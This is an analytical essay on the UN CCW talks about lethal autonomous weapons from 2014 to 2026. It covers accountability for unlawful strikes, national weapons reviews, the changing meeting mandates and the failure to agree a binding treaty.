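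Some delegates asked whether the weapons would lower the threshold for using force. Melzer thought they would not, because states would still have to settle their disputes peacefully and the decision to go to war would remain political. India expected states to use force more readily when only a few of them had the military advantage. Both could be right, because states might be more tempted to use force illegally even if the law stayed the same.

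### Who would answer for an unlawful strike

Suppose an army sends a weapon to search a valley for six hours and destroy armoured vehicles, and in the fourth hour it destroys a bus full of civilians. Ecuador asked at the start of the May meeting who would be responsible in such cases, and Norway feared that no one might be held responsible.

The programmer wrote the recognition software years earlier and never wanted it to attack buses. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so the programmer would be hard to prosecute. A prosecutor would have a stronger case if the programmer had built the weapon to kill civilians. Belarus described a hypothetical state that regards the whole adult population of an enemy country as potential soldiers and programs its weapons accordingly.

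Even if the manufacturer sold a faulty product, international criminal courts try people, not companies, and relatives who sued in a national court would probably face military secrecy and legal protections for arms suppliers. An operator who saw the bus on a screen, had time to stop the attack and did nothing is easier to blame. There may have been no operator, though, and one who had no picture, or only a second or two to act, would have a good defence.

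Commanders can be guilty of crimes that they should have prevented their subordinates from committing, but this doctrine is of little help with autonomous weapons because a machine can't commit a crime. Thilo Marauhn, a law professor at the University of Giessen, told the second legal panel that the problem was mainly one of command and control, and that the decisive moment for establishing responsibility was "the launching of the attack". He didn't think that programmers, commanders or civilian supervisors would escape legal responsibility.

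On Marauhn's view, a court would ask what the commander knew at launch. If the commander knew a bus crossed the valley every afternoon, or that the weapon had confused buses with armoured vehicles in tests, the launch could well be criminal. If the tests had gone well and the road was supposed to be closed, the strike might be an accident for which no individual is guilty. The law already has to deal with such accidents, as Australia hinted when it asked about command responsibility for a guided weapon that unexpectedly misses its target.

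In its second legal statement, given by David Akerson, ICRAC (2014) rejected the comparison with a single moment of release. It argued that Marauhn's approach implied that a human makes the final decision, when in fact the human has delegated it to a machine. ICRAC expected control and responsibility to pass gradually from people to machines. In the case of the bus, nobody had decided at launch to attack anything on that road. The weapon hit exactly what it had selected, unlike a missile that goes astray and misses the target an officer chose.

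Marauhn's approach works well when the weapon searches for ten minutes over a valley that the commander can see. The longer the search, the less the commander can foresee, so ICRAC's objection is stronger for a search of six hours or several days. Courts could respond by convicting commanders for launching a weapon to search for that long. The size of the accountability gap therefore depends partly on how strict judges would be, which nobody could know in 2014.

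According to Boulanin and Grip, Sweden considered it beyond dispute that states are legally responsible for the weapons they use in war, however many people and machines contribute to the decision. The army's state would owe reparation for the bus even if nobody identified a guilty engineer or officer. But state responsibility alone would not send anyone to prison, and the relatives would usually need their own government to press the claim.

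Boulanin and Grip contrast Sweden with Germany, where they say it remained contentious whether the machine, programmer, producer, commander, operator or state should be held accountable. They cite Marauhn's talk for this, so they may be attributing an academic's list to his government.

Simon-Michel was careful to write that a number of delegations had questioned whether an accountability gap would arise, for states or individuals. Ambassador Stevens of Sierra Leone, summing up the second legal session that morning, had referred to the need for remedies for the gap, as if its existence were settled.

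### National weapons reviews

Weapons reviews were the most popular practical proposal. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The ICRC explains in its guidance that the article covers weapons in the widest sense and the way people use them. Poison, for example, is unlawful in itself, while other weapons are unlawful only under certain conditions.

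The article binds only the parties to the protocol, which do not include the United States, Israel, India or Pakistan. The United States conducts reviews anyway, as a matter of policy. No international body checks the results, and states don't have to publish them. The ICRC notes that only a limited number of states are known to have a review procedure.

Australia confirmed in May that it reviews all new weapons. Germany wanted more discussion of how states carry out reviews and more transparency about them, and the United States was interested in further informal talks on national evaluations. The Dutch described a committee of experts that considers ethical, technical, social and political questions as well as legal ones. Simon-Michel's report records this support for reviews and the wish to exchange information on best practices.

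Sharing would have practical benefits. Boulanin, in *Implementing Article 36 weapon reviews in the light of increasing autonomy*, writes that assessing such weapons takes considerable money and technical skill, which gives states a strong incentive to cooperate. But armies and manufacturers have reasons to keep quiet about how their weapons fail.

India asked whether reviews would be sufficient, since states had agreed on Article 36 when humans were central to the use of force. Reviewers of an ordinary rifle can examine what its bullets do to a body and leave the choice of target to the soldier's training. With an autonomous weapon, part of that choice is in the software, so reviewers would have to find out how the software behaves in surroundings they may not have thought of. A later update could make their findings obsolete. India's doubt seems well founded, even though India was not bound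 by Article 36.

Pakistan objected that reviews are unilateral and that the problem required a multilateral solution. The group Article 36 (2016) later welcomed better reviews and more sharing but called national reviews insufficient. Two governments can review the same weapon in good faith and reach opposite conclusions, and the treaty article provides no way to settle the difference. The case-by-case assessment Israel proposed would also be only as good as its reviewers, and Israel had no treaty duty under Article 36 to conduct one.

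### Responsibility and reviews in later CCW texts

In 2019 the CCW's members endorsed eleven guiding principles, most of which come from the GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). The principles rule out transferring accountability to machines and call for a responsible chain of human command. They also repeat the substance of the duty to review new weapons. The group Article 36 (2019) noted that they omit human rights law, which is fundamental when governments use weapons outside war.

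The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025, the expert group's working draft, is more detailed. Under the draft, states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible "at all times" for their decisions about the weapons. States must also ensure individual accountability and have internal procedures for investigating incidents that may violate IHL. The draft includes the wording of the Martens Clause but doesn't mention human rights law by name.

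In the case of the bus in the valley, this is closer to Marauhn's position than to ICRAC's, because people are responsible for decisions and the last human decision may still be the launch. But the draft also answers ICRAC by prohibiting the use of a weapon whose effects the user can't anticipate and limit as IHL requires, and by saying that states should restrict the duration, area and number of engagements. If states applied these limits seriously, a commander who launched a six-hour search would have more to justify than in 2014. Stop Killer Robots (2026), as the campaign now calls itself, told the group in March that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control.

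The language on reviews is weaker. States "should" conduct them, and should also review later modifications that significantly affect how a weapon selects and engages targets, which partly addresses the problem of software updates. The exchange of practices is voluntary and subject to national security and commercial secrecy. In another statement that day, Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed out that reviews are already a legal obligation under Article 36. But that article does not bind states outside the protocol, so for them the recommendation goes further than the treaty.

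UNODA lists another version of the rolling text from June 2026 and two drafts of the final report, which the group adopted by consensus in early September. According to the UN transcript of that year's debate, Mexico welcomed adding predictability, explainability and traceability to the text as a basis for accountability. Traceability would help in the case of the bus, because investigators could at least reconstruct why the weapon had selected it.

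## The November 2014 decision, the handover to Michael Biontino and the later talks

Simon-Michel's report listed four possible next steps for governments, without choosing among them: exchange information, develop best practices, declare a moratorium on research or ban the weapons pre-emptively. According to Wareham, he added that most delegations thought it premature to say where the discussions would lead.

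Exchanging information and developing best practices were the least demanding options, since neither would stop a government from building any weapon. Germany and the United States had shown interest in comparing how states review new weapons. None of the five governments that had called in May for a ban was a major arms exporter.

Austria's proposed freeze covered existing programmes as well as new ones. Boulanin and Grip report that Spain thought a moratorium premature until states had agreed on its scope, and that Israel and the United States didn't comment. They present Spain and France, which also opposed the idea, as replying to Austria, but the Spanish and French statements they cite date from 13 May, three days before the Austrian one. Spain and France may have been answering Heyns, who had called for a moratorium in 2013.

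The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots asked for a ban and for the talks to move to a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). CCW members had used such groups for two decades to work on landmines, cluster munitions and explosives left behind after wars. A GGE would not commit anyone to a treaty, but the campaign hoped it would lead to one. By 2015 the campaign had a timetable, with a negotiating mandate in late 2016 and then a new Protocol VI.

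### The meeting of 13 and 14 November 2014

Simon-Michel presented his report to the annual meeting, which Ambassador Henczel of Poland chaired. Boulanin and Grip write that states welcomed the report. Reaching Critical Will's *Discussions on deadly weapons* counts twenty speakers on the subject, most of whom wanted further informal meetings that went deeper and didn't repeat what delegates had said in May. Supporters of further meetings included Cuba and Pakistan, which wanted a ban, and the United Kingdom, which was content with existing law.

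France wanted more debate on law and technology, and above all on what "autonomy" meant. The Netherlands wanted to explore meaningful human control over targeting. Article 36 suggested that states explain how they controlled the weapons they already had, because having a person somewhere "in" or "on" the loop did not guarantee adequate control.

Russia doubted "the wisdom of continuing the discussion work on this topic", but it didn't block a decision. India thought the existing mandate was broad enough and saw no reason to change it. India's position was strong because the body works by consensus, and the old wording was the only text every member had already accepted.

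Sierra Leone wanted more attention to the rights to life, dignity and legal remedy, and proposed a "hybrid" forum for disarmament and human rights. Austria and Ireland also valued a parallel debate in the Human Rights Council. The members did not take up the hybrid forum, and a state that relied on its veto in the CCW had little reason to risk losing it.

Cuba, the Holy See, Pakistan and Palestine warned that talks on future weapons should not draw attention away from armed drones, which armies were already using. Cuba wanted a protocol on armed drones. The members limited the mandate to "emerging technologies", and Russia told the 2015 meeting that the members had agreed to leave drones out.

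### Three mandates compared

Henczel closed the debate by proposing five days of informal discussions "with documentation". Nobody objected, according to Reaching Critical Will, but the adopted text says "up to five days" and doesn't mention documentation. The word probably referred to official papers in all the UN languages, which cost money but help small delegations prepare. It is unclear who had it removed. The change made little practical difference, because the next meeting lasted the full five days and its main preparatory papers appeared in the official languages.

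The mandate of November 2014 otherwise stayed close to the one from 2013. The members changed more in 2015, as the texts published by UNODA and Wareham show:

| | Adopted 2013 | Adopted 2014 | Adopted 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting | 13–16 May 2014 | 13–17 April 2015 | 11–15 April 2016 |
| Length | Four days | Up to five days | Up to five days |
| Task | "discuss" | "discuss" | "discuss further" |
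| Who reports | The Chairperson, "under his own responsibility" | The Chair of the Meeting of Experts, "under his or her own responsibility" | The Chairperson of the meeting of experts, "in his personal capacity" |
| "Objectively reflecting the discussions held" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Report goes to | 2014 annual meeting | 2015 annual meeting | Fifth Review Conference, 2016 |
| Power to recommend | None | None | By consensus, on further work |

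India's phrase about the "objectives and purposes" of the convention is in all three. The most useful change in 2014 separated two jobs that Simon-Michel had combined, chairing the annual meeting and reporting on the experts' talks. The 2014 text gave the Chairperson only "overall responsibility" and left the report to a separate chair of the experts' meeting, so Henczel could give that job to someone else.

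The power to make recommendations, added in 2015, let the participants agree on something for the first time. It also let any state veto the recommendations, which no state could do with a chair's report. The chair no longer had an explicit duty to be objective, perhaps because the members could now rely on their own text.

### How Biontino became chair

Wareham writes that Henczel held consultations and then appointed Michael Biontino, the German ambassador, apparently after the November meeting. Biontino was in post by 26 January 2015, when campaigners met him to discuss the April meeting, and may well have been by 14 January, the date of their letter setting out their aims.

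Biontino knew the subject from the technical session of May 2014, where he had chaired the debate between Arkin and Sharkey and summed up the dispute over autonomy. Like Simon-Michel, he was a national representative as well as a chair. He had spoken for Germany, which wanted governments to agree that human control over the decision to kill was vital.

A few weeks before the April meeting, Biontino circulated a "food-for-thought" paper on the issues to be covered, with an annotated programme of work. Simon-Michel had also put questions to delegates in his agenda, but Biontino asked governments to send written policy papers beforehand. Only five of the ninety countries that attended did so: Austria, Chile, Cuba, Japan and Pakistan. This suggests that many still had no settled policy.

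### The April 2015 meeting

Biontino kept Simon-Michel's format of expert talks followed by debate, but had eight friends of the chair instead of four. He invited thirty speakers, ten of them women. Croatia and the campaigners had asked for women speakers in November, and the campaigners had given him an eight-page list of women experts. Bonnie Docherty and Heather Roff, who had spoken for campaign groups in 2014, were now among the invited experts. Scharre, Heyns and Richter returned.

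The agenda changed more than the format. The 2014 technical session had begun with the question of how autonomy differs from automaticity, which led directly to the dispute over definitions. Biontino instead scheduled two sessions on "characteristics". One dealt with meaningful human control and autonomy in a weapon's critical functions, the approach the ICRC had recommended. The other covered civilian uses of the same technology and lessons from the bans on biological and chemical weapons. There was also one session on international humanitarian law, one on human rights and ethics, and one on international security.

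Governments disagreed widely in the session on human control. In the opening debate, 18 states had expressed interest in the concept. But France, which Wareham had counted among its supporters in 2014, now called it "too vague" and suggested looking at predictability. India said that its doubts had "deepened", and Pakistan was "equally confused". China warned against assuming that states which had kept quiet were in favour. Russia moved closer to the idea and spoke for the first time of the "unacceptability of losing control" over weapons. Biontino had given human control more prominence than Simon-Michel's report, which gave it two sentences, and the concept now had more supporters but also more open critics.

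The arguments about a ban advanced a little. Stuart Russell, an artificial intelligence researcher, told delegates that a ban would not hold back beneficial uses of the technology, which partly answered France's objection to a moratorium. Two of the three legal speakers rejected both a ban and a moratorium and recommended weapons reviews. China asked why states had created the CCW if the existing duty to review weapons was enough. Greece asked supporters of a ban what its legal basis would be if the weapons could comply fully with the law of war. It could think only of the Martens Clause, and doubted that this would be enough. Bolivia, Ghana and Palestine nevertheless joined the states calling for a ban.

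Germany's influence on the programme was clearest in the attention given to transparency. Simon-Michel had reported that some delegates wanted it alongside weapons reviews. Biontino gave it half of the last thematic session, and in his paper he asked whether there should be a mechanism to monitor the acquisition of autonomous weapons. Germany told the meeting that it was ready to support a "transparency instrument". Sweden liked the proposals for sharing information, but China, India, Russia and Belarus called the subject premature. India added that talking only about transparency would legitimise the weapons.

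When Biontino opened the debate on next steps soon afterwards, he spoke of "widespread" calls to focus on transparency, which was a generous description of the session that had just ended. Wareham had reason to record the objections carefully, because her organisation feared that transparency would replace a ban, but she names the states that objected. Simon-Michel had handled a similar conflict better when he listed a moratorium that his own government opposed.

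Delegates had more opportunity to check Biontino's report than Simon-Michel's. Biontino presented parts of it during the week, showed the whole draft on the last day and took comments from India, Cuba, the United States and others. It was 27 or 28 pages long (Wareham gives both figures), compared with four for Simon-Michel's. Like the 2014 report, it remained the chair's own text, and the meeting did not adopt it.

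No state that spoke on the last day opposed further talks, and at least a dozen supported a formal expert group, including Austria, Germany, the Netherlands and Pakistan. The United States was flexible. India was cautious, France wanted to renew the mandate unchanged, and the United Kingdom preferred another informal meeting. That November the members agreed to hold another informal meeting, which, unlike the first, could make recommendations.

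### From the third informal meeting to November 2026

Biontino also chaired the April 2016 meeting. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016) counted 94 countries there, an unusually high number for an informal meeting. The participants used their new power to recommend a GGE. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, expected the group to meet for six weeks over 2017 and 2018 and discuss "options". According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the reports of the three informal meetings contributed to the members' later decisions. In December 2016 the Review Conference set up the group, which first met in November 2017.

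The formal group adopted principles in 2018 and 2019 but failed to agree on a report in 2021. In November 2024, Russia held up the members' annual meeting by blocking its rules of procedure, according to Stop Killer Robots' *First CCW meeting after UNGA resolution maintains status quo* (2024). The UN General Assembly then ordered additional consultations in New York, which Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (2024) presents as an attempt to speed up slow talks. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* says the 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes. In September 2026 the expert group finally agreed on a text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the text "significantly watered down" but also reports record support for negotiating binding rules.

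The Seventh Review Conference had to decide what to do with that text. More than 100 states wanted new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting, describes an all-night session that ended just before 5 a.m. on 21 November. Russia would not accept a mandate for a binding treaty, so the members agreed only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may impose no legal obligations. Bot Mutiny had reported before the conference that the United States was trying to block binding rules too. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) also stresses that the members could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

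### Whether the slow pace was worth it

The best argument for the weak mandates is that stronger ones would probably have failed. Russia doubted in 2014 that the talks should continue at all, and India wanted no change to the mandate. A proposal for a formal group might have ended the process after four days of discussion. Negotiating without the main military powers can produce a treaty that they don't join. Supporters of a ban on cluster munitions (shells and bombs that scatter smaller explosives) concluded a treaty outside the CCW in 2008, and Boulanin and Grip note that all the main producers and users stayed out of it.

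Human Rights Watch drew a different lesson from such treaties. It told the 2015 meeting that military lawyers had called the bans on landmines and cluster munitions unnecessary, and that the bans had since saved hundreds of thousands of lives. So a treaty can do good even if the countries with the largest armies don't join, though a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably do less good if those countries build most of them.

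The consequences of delay have also become more serious. In May 2014, most delegations were discussing future weapons. In August 2026, the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC said in a joint statement, quoted in PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, that a race towards greater autonomy was "already well underway". Human Rights Watch cites a growing number of reports that armies are using autonomous weapons in battle. If those reports are right, the pre-emptive ban that Simon-Michel listed is no longer possible, and any prohibition would now require governments to give up weapons they already have.

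Little of that delay is due to the decision of November 2014. A formal group could have started perhaps two years earlier, but it would have worked under the same consensus rule that held up the actual group from 2017 onwards. The slow mandates kept Russia and the United States in the talks, and both joined the consensus on the September 2026 text. But after twelve years, neither had agreed to binding rules. The states that wanted a treaty could have negotiated one among themselves, as they did for cluster munitions, but they had a reason to put that off as long as the CCW talks continued.
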